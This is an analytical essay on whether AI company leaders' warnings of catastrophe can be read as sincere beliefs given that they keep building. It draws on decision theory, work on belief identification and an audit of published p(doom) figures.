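# Separating beliefs from values and incentives when inferring AI executives' risk views from conduct

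## The puzzle of executives who warn of catastrophe and keep building

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some of the people who run these firms have said publicly that the technology might end in catastrophe, and a few have given probabilities. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists a 25 percent chance of things going very badly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and as much as 20 percent from Elon Musk, whose companies include a rival developer. Both men have continued to build the technology. An observer can try to infer what they believe from their words and conduct, but neither translates directly into a belief. People speak for many reasons, and their actions depend on their beliefs but also on what they want, what their position demands of them and what they think their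 own choice would change.

The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In his thread, reproduced in Queally (2026), Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability and can improve its own design. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

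Coxon also raised the obvious objection himself, asking why they are still building it if they believe this. He answered that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he said, but they think that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build it first.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, a longer window than Coxon's, at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about what may come once AI systems improve themselves, a caveat that Fox Business' *Anthropic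 researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes but many retellings dropped. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity that concern at AI developers tends to rise with seniority. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

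None of the three runs a company. Coxon's and Marks's accounts of what their superiors think are second-hand, and outsiders cannot check them. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that Anthropic responded publicly that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Anthropic has an interest in describing its product favorably, and its response does not show how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

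Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and was putting his money where his mouth is. By Coxon's own account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the shares were not yet his. He left after four months, and employees must stay six before any of their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep). The shares he would soon have owned may well have been worth a lot, because the company was approaching a stock market listing that might value it at close to $2 trillion. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, so he has kept a financial interest in the industry, and all of these details rest on his word. Giving up the shares is evidence of his sincerity only to the extent that someone less sincere would have been less likely to do it.

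Observers disagreed about Hubinger's post. According to Axios, many saw it as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing ahead of the listing. Skeptics described in Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) think that talk of extinction promotes the product by making it seem all-powerful. Critics in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* add that the big firms want regulation that only they can afford. But Axios's reporters had spoken with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly spooked. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whose post appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent higher chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers asked whether he would still say so once the listing had brought in billions. The question is fair, because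 he gives up nothing by making such an offer while nobody can accept it.

These readings are more compatible than they seem. Hubinger's post could be a blunder precisely because he meant it. A company can also profit from a fear its staff sincerely feel. The marketing reading counts against sincerity only if the speaker would have said nothing, or something milder, without anything to gain.

### Two quick inferences and what they leave out

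People can draw opposite conclusions about whether an executive who warns of catastrophe and keeps building believes the warnings. They may infer that the executive doesn't believe them, because someone who did would stop building, or that the executive must believe them, because making them goes against the executive's own interest. Each inference is a shortcut that depends on an unstated premise, which is easier to see with a little decision theory.

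Take a market trader deciding at dawn whether to set up her stall. Her *credence* in rain is the degree of belief she has in it, expressed as a probability; say it is 0.3. *Utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by her own lights, and here dollars can stand in for it. A dry day at the stall is worth 200 to her, a wet day costs her 100 in spoiled goods, and a day at home is worth 0. To get the *expected utility* of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in it and adds up the results:

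Open the stall: 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × (−100) = 110

Stay at home: 0

She opens. She isn't lying when she tells a neighbor that it may well rain.

If her goods are delicate and a wet day at the market means a loss of 1,800, opening has an expected utility of 140 − 540 = −400, so she stays at home. If the market also fines her 500 for an empty pitch, staying at home has a utility of −500, so she opens. If there is no fine but she stores her goods in an open yard, where rain ruins them whether she trades or not, staying at home saves nothing, and she should open unless she is certain of rain. Her credence in rain is 0.3 in all three cases. Her decision changes because of how much she minds the loss, what the market would do to her, and whether her choice makes any difference to the goods.

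Anyone who concludes that executives cannot believe their own warnings is making four assumptions without noticing. On goals, they assume that the executive cares more about avoiding a catastrophe than about whatever success would bring. On incentives, they assume that he could stop without giving up more than he is willing to. On impact, they assume that stopping would reduce the danger, when it might only let someone else take the lead. They also make a psychological assumption, that he applies the belief to his work at all. If any of these assumptions is false, an executive can believe the warning and keep building.

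Coxon explains Anthropic's conduct in terms of impact, while Marks pointed to both impact and incentives. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, rejects money as an excuse. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow class of system, AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and almost no supervision, and that the labs could drop this work with essentially no effect on projected revenue. If he is right, commercial pressure seems a weak explanation. But he gives no figures, and Hubinger said he was worried about self-improving systems generally, which would be much harder to separate from a frontier lab's business.

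The second shortcut also needs a premise about incentives, namely that the warning is against the speaker's interest. The marketing critics deny this. A warning may also bring rewards other than money, such as a reputation for candor or a hearing from legislators, so the premise also depends on what the speaker wants. Some warnings would be issued whether or not the speaker believed them. Nolan points out that both companies must disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the prospectuses they file before selling shares to the public. Readers can infer very little about what a chief executive privately believes from a disclosure that securities lawyers insist on.

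Executives may even have an incentive to understate the risk. Coxon claims that they tone their fears down in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that the labs routinely downplay the danger. If that is right, the probability of catastrophe an executive gives in public might be lower than the one he believes. Whether incentives push people to overstate or understate the risk is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a researcher with friends in the safety field and a chief executive about to take a company public.

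### Five explanations

Once the missing premises are in view, there are five main ways to account for an executive who warns and builds.

1. The executive is sincere and thinks that taking part lowers the risk. This is Coxon's description of Anthropic. Nolan reports a related hope at both companies, that more powerful models will themselves work out how to make their successors safe.
2. The executive is sincere and accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits. Newport guesses at something close to this. He suspects that the labs' leaders hold to a kind of technological salvation creed, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.
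3. The executive is sincere but constrained by the firm. Investors, directors and staff may be able to keep the work going without him, or replace him if he resists. Marks's remark about commercial pressure fits here, although he was speaking of companies and not of the individuals at their head.
4. The executive has compartmentalized the belief or deceived himself. To compartmentalize is to hold a belief that guides some thoughts and choices without applying it to others that it bears on, which is roughly what Coxon alleged of many people at OpenAI. Self-deception could also touch a neighboring belief. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps people justify pressing ahead. A person might be quite honest about the danger of AI and still fool himself about his rivals.
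5. The executive is insincere. Usually people mean by this that he claims more fear than he has. If Coxon is right about the press statements, some executives claim less.

Real people will not always fit one of these. A founder might have joined the race to make it safer, come to enjoy the prospect of winning, and now have a board that would not let him leave. If Philip Ball is right in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a warning could also be sincere today but have begun as self-promotion. He argues that the technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men making machines that the rest of us cannot understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. In that myth, the product is extremely dangerous because its makers are geniuses.

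### What depends on the answer

Politicians already cite AI executives' stated fears as evidence. Huamani reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, announcing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, argued that the people making the technology admit it could threaten humanity's future. His argument is weaker than it looks if the executives are exaggerating their fears to impress investors, and stronger if they are understating them.

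The right rules also depend on which explanation is true. An executive who builds only because others would build worse should welcome a binding limit on everybody, and so should one who wants to stop but cannot get his firm to agree. Coxon thinks pacing agreements between American labs have become more feasible. An executive who has weighed the risk and accepted it for the benefits has no such reason to welcome a limit, so regulators would have to constrain him against his wishes. If an executive's warnings are insincere, regulators would need to examine whether the rules he recommends would mostly burden his smaller competitors. The explanations also matter for predicting conduct. If a rival paused tomorrow, the first executive would lose his reason for hurrying, while one who had been after the prize all along would see an opening.

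How dangerous AI is remains a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their page that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and that finding out requires studying the technology. Likewise, proving that an executive was sincere or lying about his fear would not show whether the systems are dangerous.

Yet a sincere belief can be *evidence* of danger, just as a mechanic's refusal to ride in a car he has inspected is evidence about the brakes. An executive's belief informs the rest of us only to the extent that he knows or understands something we don't. Axios argues that insiders do, because they see models that the public has not. Hubinger's remark that self-improvement is happening faster than his company had thought is a claim to such knowledge, and internal records could in principle support it. But Axios concedes in the same article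 that the warnings are vague and impossible to validate. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's observation that Coxon had revealed no non-public information, and Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubts how much Coxon could have learned about Anthropic's inner workings in a few months.

The numbers are not a sign of secret knowledge either. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. That is close to Hubinger's figure, and it came four years earlier from a much wider group. If an executive holds his estimate for the same reasons as those researchers, stating it publicly adds little to what was already known.

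Agreement among insiders needs the same care. When colleagues read the same internal documents and talk to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, and public attention doesn't strengthen it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the more than 100 million views of Coxon's post with the 6.1 million for a nearly identical warning from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that Leike's audience was smaller mainly because he spoke before the public had turned against data centers.

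## Why conduct alone cannot reveal both beliefs and goals

Someone who could see only whether the market trader's stall was open would have to infer both how likely she thought rain was and how much she minded it. An observer of an AI executive has the same difficulty, and a little algebra shows how large it is.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an executive can either build or abstain, and set the utility of abstaining at zero. If building goes well, he counts the result as better than abstaining by an amount G. If it ends in catastrophe, he counts the result as worse than abstaining by an amount L. Both are his own valuations, so G might stand for cured diseases, personal wealth or a place in history. Call his credence that building would end in catastrophe p. The expected utility of building is then

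(1 − p) × G − p × L

He builds if this comes to more than zero, which happens when

p < G / (G + L)

This condition is equivalent to L/G < (1 − p)/p, where L/G is how many times larger the loss from catastrophe would be than the gain from success. Each credence p therefore sets an upper limit on L/G.

| Credence in catastrophe (p) | He builds if L/G is below | If L/G is 2 | If L/G is 5 | If L/G is 20 |
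|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | builds | builds | builds |
| 10% | 9 | builds | builds | abstains |
| 25% | 3 | builds | abstains | abstains |

An observer who sees the executive build can rule out only the three cells marked "abstains." He might put the probability of catastrophe at 2 percent and consider it 20 times as bad as success is good, or put the probability at 25 percent and consider it only twice as bad. Infinitely many other pairs of probability and value fit his conduct just as well.

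Building is still some evidence of what an executive believes. If an observer knew that an executive's L/G was at least 99, building would show that his credence in catastrophe was below 1 percent. People who say that executives can't believe their own warnings are using their own ratio, which for human extinction may be enormous. An observer can also start with a credence and infer the ratio. Anyone who reads Dario Amodei's 25 percent as the p in this rule has to conclude that he considers catastrophe less than three times as bad as success is good. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but each inference requires a number that the observer can't get from conduct alone.

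The rule also treats abstaining as safe. If a rival would build the same thing anyway, L is smaller and building passes the test more easily.

### Reading beliefs from bets

One decision is weak evidence, but many together might be stronger. In an essay published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which they would bet on it. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in 1954. On his account, an observer who knew a person's preferences among all possible bets could work out the person's probabilities, provided those preferences were consistent. For example, if the trader will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, she assigns rain a probability of 0.3.

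But this only works if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If rain would ruin her, she might value a dollar more on a wet day and so pay more than 30 cents for the ticket, without thinking rain any more likely. Economists call this *state-dependent utility* because the value she places on a reward depends on which state of the world occurs. Ramsey recognized this problem and worked with events he called "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care whether they happen.

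More betting data doesn't solve the problem, as the economist Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains. An expected utility is a sum of products, and each product is a credence multiplied by a utility. An observer can double the credence he ascribes to someone in a given state, halve all the utilities in that state, and get the same product. Take two executives:

Credence 10%, G = 1, L = 5: 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

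Credence 25%, G = 1.2, L = 2: 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

The totals match, and so does each part. If the rest of their utilities differ in the same proportions, the two men will agree about every option that changes only what they would get in each state, such as building a smaller system or buying insurance. No number of such choices would show an observer which of them was more afraid. This is a failure of *identification*, meaning that the available data could not, even in principle, single out one explanation.

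When the mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, Savage replied that it was serious but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". *Expected Utility in 3D* (2018) describes a further source of ambiguity, called act-dependence: the numbers may also vary with the option chosen. For example, an executive might mind a disaster he caused more than the same disaster caused by a competitor.

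### The wife and the insurance policy

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives a numerical version of the standard illustration, which is set in a hospital. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, has left a man completely paralyzed, and it is unclear whether he will recover within the year. His wife privately believes he has a 10 percent chance of doing so. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it.

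An economist would badly misjudge the wife's belief by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he is paralyzed. Since she is indifferent between buying and not buying at that price, the economist would infer that she considers recovery nine times as likely as paralysis, and so gives him a 90 percent chance of recovering.

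In fact she cares much more about money in a world where her husband is well and they can spend it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her there, then the loss weighs 0.1 × 81 × 10,000 = 81,000 and the gain weighs 0.9 × 1 × 90,000 = 81,000, so she would refuse to pay more if her credence that he is well were 10 percent. If the factor were 9, the same refusal would imply a credence of 50 percent. Her dealings with the insurer don't show which factor is right.

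Paying the wife for an accurate forecast doesn't help. Experimenters often dock a person's pay by the square of the forecast's error, but Tsakas shows that she would still answer 90 percent, because she would rather have the money if her husband recovers than if he doesn't. If a specialist then put his chance of recovery at 10 percent, the experimenter might accuse her of wishful thinking, although she privately agrees with the specialist. A forecasting contest about AI catastrophe with cash prizes would have the same flaw.

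The insurer can ignore this problem, because every pair of beliefs and values that fits the wife's past choices gives the same predictions about which policies she will buy. But suppose the husband's employer will renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 percent, and wants to use his wife's opinion as a guide. The employer needs her actual credence, and would make a bad decision by inferring it from her insurance choices. Someone who only wants to forecast whether an executive will go on building under present conditions is like the insurer. But a senator who cites the executive's fear as evidence of danger needs to know the executive's actual credence, just as the employer needs to know the wife's.

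### Bets on extinction

The wife could collect her $100,000, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. A ticket that pays a million dollars in that event is worth nothing to a person, whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent. In the hospital example, the relative value of a dollar was unknown. Here, a dollar is worth nothing if humanity goes extinct, so the price someone would pay for the ticket doesn't reveal how likely they think extinction is. Larger prizes don't help. Tsakas describes a method due to the economist Edi Karni in which people's answers approach their real credence as the payments grow without limit, but it doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to spend the money.

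The bet can also be structured as a loan. Someone who fears extinction takes $100 today and promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if the world still exists. Suppose a borrower will repay at most $217. He might put the chance of extinction at 25 percent and discount future money at 5 percent a year, or he might see no chance of extinction and discount future money at about 8 percent a year. He might also just be short of cash.

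### Impatience and low credence look alike

A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a person reduces the weight of later outcomes, and it affects the decision to build as well as the loan. A loss ten years off keeps 61 percent of its weight at a rate of 5 percent a year (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰) and 16 percent at a rate of 20 percent (1 ÷ 1.2¹⁰). So an executive with a 25 percent credence in catastrophe and the higher rate gives it about as much weight as someone with a 6.6 percent credence and the lower rate. That comparison leaves out the gain, which is more likely in the view of the person with the lower credence in catastrophe. If the gain arrives at once, the executive with the 25 percent credence and the higher rate would build in the same cases as someone with a credence of about 8 percent and the lower rate.

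An observer who sees an executive press ahead may mistake impatience for optimism. But impatience favors building only if the gains come before the loss. An executive who hopes mainly for medical cures ten years from now must discount those too, and if the cures and the catastrophe would arrive together, the discount rate doesn't affect the decision. The catastrophe also has to be fairly distant. Even at a discount rate of 20 percent a year, a loss three years away keeps 58 percent of its weight. If the people building AI fear a catastrophe by the end of this decade, as Jacob Coxon claimed, impatience can't explain much of their willingness to build it.

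In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar found that choices alone do not reveal a person's discount rate, because different rates fit the same choices if the utilities differ to match. To estimate the rate, a researcher needs something that changes a person's later prospects without changing the current value of his options. For an AI executive, that might be a discovery that moved the likely date of danger from five years away to fifteen and changed nothing else, but real news of that kind would also affect investors, regulators and rivals. Researchers using such models also usually estimate people's expectations from how often events have happened in the past, and AI catastrophes have no such record.

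### When the executive may not reason well

The break-even rule assumes that the executive acts competently on his beliefs and goals. If he might not, even the ceiling in the table is unreliable. An executive might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and think it would be 20 times as bad as success would be good. Under the rule he should not build, but he might build anyway out of habit, or because he never applies the belief to his work.

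Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that conduct alone cannot reveal what a person wants if the person may make mistakes. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives the value the person puts on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into conduct, mistakes included. Even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that conduct when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces exactly this conduct whatever the person wants.

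That planner looks like a cheat, and the obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- The person wants nothing and just acts as he does.
- He wants, at every moment, to do precisely what he is doing.
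- He wants to avoid precisely what he is doing, and always picks the worst option by his own lights.

Each absurd explanation takes hardly more space to write down than a bare description of the conduct it explains. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to give the size of each such effect. A sensible explanation is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones, and Occam's razor would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture.

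Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a reversal that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any sensible explanation of a person's conduct can be changed by reversing everything he wants and reversing his planner, so that he chooses the actions that serve his goals worst. The new explanation predicts the same conduct and is barely longer. The same conduct therefore fits an executive who dreads a catastrophe and works competently to prevent one, and an executive who longs for a catastrophe and reliably chooses the wrong means. To tell them apart, the observer needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, and infer that people must share such assumptions and didn't get them from observation.

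One objection is that the same reasoning would imply that physicists can't discover the laws of nature, which hardly anyone believes. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that simply lists every event, and that law would be about as short as the shortest description of the events. The parallel is imperfect because physicists mainly want to predict what happens, or would happen, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer could predict the person's conduct perfectly. The observer still couldn't divide that conduct into wants and errors.

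A stronger reply to the conjecture is that a sensible explanation, though complicated, may be no more complicated than its rivals. If people really do have goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces their conduct might work by modeling those goals and flaws. The absurd explanations would then be longer, because each would have to contain the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled this out. Even so, the reversed double would be longer by only a couple of minus signs, and such a small difference is a weak reason to conclude that someone does not want the world to end.

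People's statements also give an observer some evidence about which of their choices are lapses, as when a man watching television says he ought to be exercising. But the observer must assume that the man means what he says, and whether AI executives mean what they say is the point in dispute.

Judging executives is less difficult in practice than the theorem suggests. Everyday assumptions about human motives rule out the three absurd explanations and the reversed double. They don't settle whether an executive is ambitious, afraid of a rival or failing to apply what he believes, because all of these are common. Simplicity can still help somewhat. If assuming that an executive is sincere requires a new excuse for each of his decisions, and assuming that he is insincere requires none, the excuses count against his sincerity.

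### What would restore identification

Baccelli (2015) argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices. Researchers have proposed several kinds of extra evidence, and some would be easier to get from an executive than others.

**Choices at varied stakes.** Suppose an executive builds while the prospective gain is large and stops once it shrinks to a certain size. The point at which he stops gives his exact credence instead of only a ceiling on it. If he stops just as L/G reaches 9, his credence is 10 percent. But an observer still has to know L/G. The economist Jacques Drèze addressed this problem in 1961 by looking at choices that affect the chance of the event itself. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (G + L) to the executive, whatever his credence.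 If the most he would sacrifice for that cut is a tenth of G, then L must be nine times G, and his decision to build implies a credence below 10 percent.

Drake Thomas has said he would give up his Anthropic equity for a 1 percent higher chance of survival. Taken at face value, this shows how he values survival against money, but not how likely he thinks extinction is. Executives face real choices of this kind when they set a safety budget or delay a release. But the gain, the competition and the evidence of danger tend to change from one decision to the next, and outsiders seldom know how much risk the executive expected the decision to remove.

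An easier method is to stipulate the probabilities. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using the choices a person says he would make under given probabilities. An interviewer could ask an executive whether he would continue if the risk were 5 percent, then 20, then 50. The figure at which he would stop equals G/(G + L). An executive can answer in a minute, but he doesn't have to act on his answer and may adjust it to suit investors.

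**Proxy questions.** Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something else. Suppose the paralyzed man enters a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The experimenter asks his wife how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. She says 80 percent and 40 percent. Weighted by her probability that he recovers, these answers must average to the known 50 percent, so that probability must be 25 percent (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50). Her probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Since the placebo has a probability of 0.5, her credence that he recovers without the drug, which the insurance policy could not reveal, is 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 percent.

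The method rests on four conditions. The wife must not care which treatment her husband had once she knows whether he has recovered. A placebo must not change her credence from what it was before the trial. She must accept that the odds of getting the drug are even, and she must think the drug makes a difference. Tsakas concedes that choices can test only the last condition. These conditions are much easier to believe than the implausible assumption they replace, that she doesn't care about her husband's health. But because choices can't test the other three, the method doesn't refute Baccelli's view that choices alone are not enough.

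Tsakas also applies the idea to the chief executive of a drug company, who has an obvious stake in how many patients recover. The proxy is the patients' age, whose distribution the executive knows. An AI executive has no population of past catastrophes to draw on, but a proxy could still be built for him. He might be told that an outside laboratory has declared his new model safe, and that the laboratory is equally likely to have tested the model properly or to have issued the verdict at random. He would then estimate how likely it is that the test was real, first assuming that the model later causes a serious accident and then assuming that it doesn't. Someone must be able to reward accurate answers afterwards, so this would work for accidents that people survive but not for extinction. No head of a frontier AI firm appears to have answered questions like these in public.

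A less ambitious test checks only whether a reported belief is too high, too low or honest. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) gives the example of a Democrat who reports how likely her candidate is to win, under a scheme in which accuracy improves her chance of a prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. The first yields both the prize and a donation to her candidate's campaign, or neither. The second yields only one of the two. If she prefers the first, she values the prize more when her candidate wins, and that preference will have pushed her reported probability above her real one. If she prefers the second, she reported too low a figure, and if she is indifferent, she reported honestly. For an AI executive, the donation might go to safety research, though the report would again have to concern an event after which somebody could still award the prize.

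Observers of AI executives have more outside evidence about values than any other kind of evidence. It includes essays, interviews, earlier careers, charitable giving, the testimony of colleagues, and acts that would have been harder for an insincere person. It also includes trades in a company's shares, though these call for more caution because they also depend on a person's need for cash. The evidence is most useful when it dates from before the executive had anything to gain from AI. If someone had argued for years that human extinction would be at least 19 times as bad as the best achievable future would be good, and then founded an AI company, the break-even rule would put his credence in extinction below 5 percent. His credence could still be higher if he had changed his values, if he wasn't applying the belief to his work, or if he thought the danger would be much the same without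 him.

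## Checking what a stated percentage means

An observer who uses Dario Amodei's 25 percent as p in the break-even rule assumes that the figure is a credence and that it refers to the catastrophe the observer has in mind. Either assumption could be false even if Amodei was honest. People in the field ask one another for a *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Two executives could therefore give the same number for very different fears.

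### What the executives said

The many lists of p(doom) figures make the record look more complete than it is. Amodei's answer of September 2025 is the best documented, because he gave it on stage to Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported it. For 2023, Oreskovic's *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023) describes a conference interview, and Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes a remark without its context. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke about p(doom) on the podcast *Hard Fork*, but the source for his words is a listener's summary in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. The answer from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes from *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations by the campaign group ControlAI. Journalists often repeat Elon Musk's figure, but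 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives it without quoting him.

Second-hand figures can easily be wrong. A forum post, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, attributes an estimate of about 10 percent to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from a podcast interview. In Axios's account of the same conversation, the interviewer, Lex Fridman, gave the 10 percent figure and Pichai gave no number. The research group AI Impacts, which collects such quotations, warns that they may be outdated or lack context, and that strong selection affects who gets quoted and which of their words are used.

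| Speaker, date and setting | Words | Question | Event and time limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023, Fortune conference | "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" | Is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | Undefined; no date | Oreskovic |
| Amodei, 2023, setting not given | 10 to 25 percent that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" | Not given | Disaster "on the scale of human civilization"; no date | Newcomer |
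| Amodei, September 2025, Axios summit | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | His p(doom) number | Undefined; no date | Axios |
| Musk, by June 2025 | "as high as 20%" (Axios's words) | Not given | AI destroys the world; no date | Axios |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Yes." | Is superintelligence still the greatest threat to mankind's existence? | Threat to existence; no date | ControlAI |
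| Hassabis, February 2024, *Hard Fork* | "nonsense to put a probability on it", but "non-zero" | His p(doom) | Undefined; no date | *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* |
| Pichai, June 2025, Fridman's podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | His p(doom) | Undefined; no date | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, date not given | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not given | Doom; no date | Axios |

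Nobody in the table gave a date. Evan Hubinger's figure is much clearer, since he said that AI might kill all humans within ten years.

By answering "Yes," Altman ranked superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind, but he didn't say how likely it was. A 2 percent risk could be the greatest threat if all the others were smaller. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, also gives no probability. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

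A stated percentage can depend heavily on which event it refers to. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026, according to Axios. In a 2023 essay, he gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance that most people would die. A journalist could truthfully have reported either figure as his p(doom).

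### What Amodei's 25 percent covers

VandeHei asked for a p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well". News outlets supplied their own descriptions of the bad outcome. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called it a "society-ending disaster". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* linked the figure to job losses and security risks, although the article treats his job forecasts as a separate part of the conversation.

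Those forecasts are a reason to doubt the headline. Windows Central reports that Amodei had predicted up to half of white-collar jobs could vanish within five years and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. If he thought this likely and counted it as things going really, really badly, he would have put the chance of that outcome above 25 percent. So he probably had something worse than mass unemployment in mind, though his "could" leaves open whether he thought the job losses likely.

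The two figures also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a mixed result, such as a booming economy in which a tenth of the workforce can't find a job. A careful forecaster would have assigned it some. He seems to have arrived at 75 by subtracting 25 from 100.

Extinction would count as things going really, really badly, but so would many disasters that people survive. If the 25 percent is a credence, it sets an upper limit on how likely Amodei thinks extinction is, but no lower limit. If he divided the risk as Christiano did, about 10 of the 25 percentage points would be for the death of most people. Axios had no good reason to present his earlier range of 10 to 25 percent as the chance that AI "wipes away our species".

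The wider event also makes the values implied by the break-even rule seem less harsh. A ceiling of three on L/G sounds callous if the loss is extinction, but less so if it is an average over extinction and disasters from which people could recover.

### Tests for a credence

A speaker who states a credence should be able to say what would happen and by when. The date makes a large difference. If the danger were the same every year, a 25 percent risk over ten years would be about 2.8 percent a year, but over a century it would be about 0.3 percent a year.

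The figure should also be consistent with the speaker's related answers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC in 2023 that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent. Some of the estimates behind that figure were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI or its users would turn it against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives a little over 25 percent. Some such attacks would presumably fail, so his 20 percent is roughly consistent with these estimates.

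A credence shouldn't move much when the question is reworded. In the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer doubled when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. A catastrophe through loss of control is only one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more probable than all kinds together, so the wording must have affected the answers.

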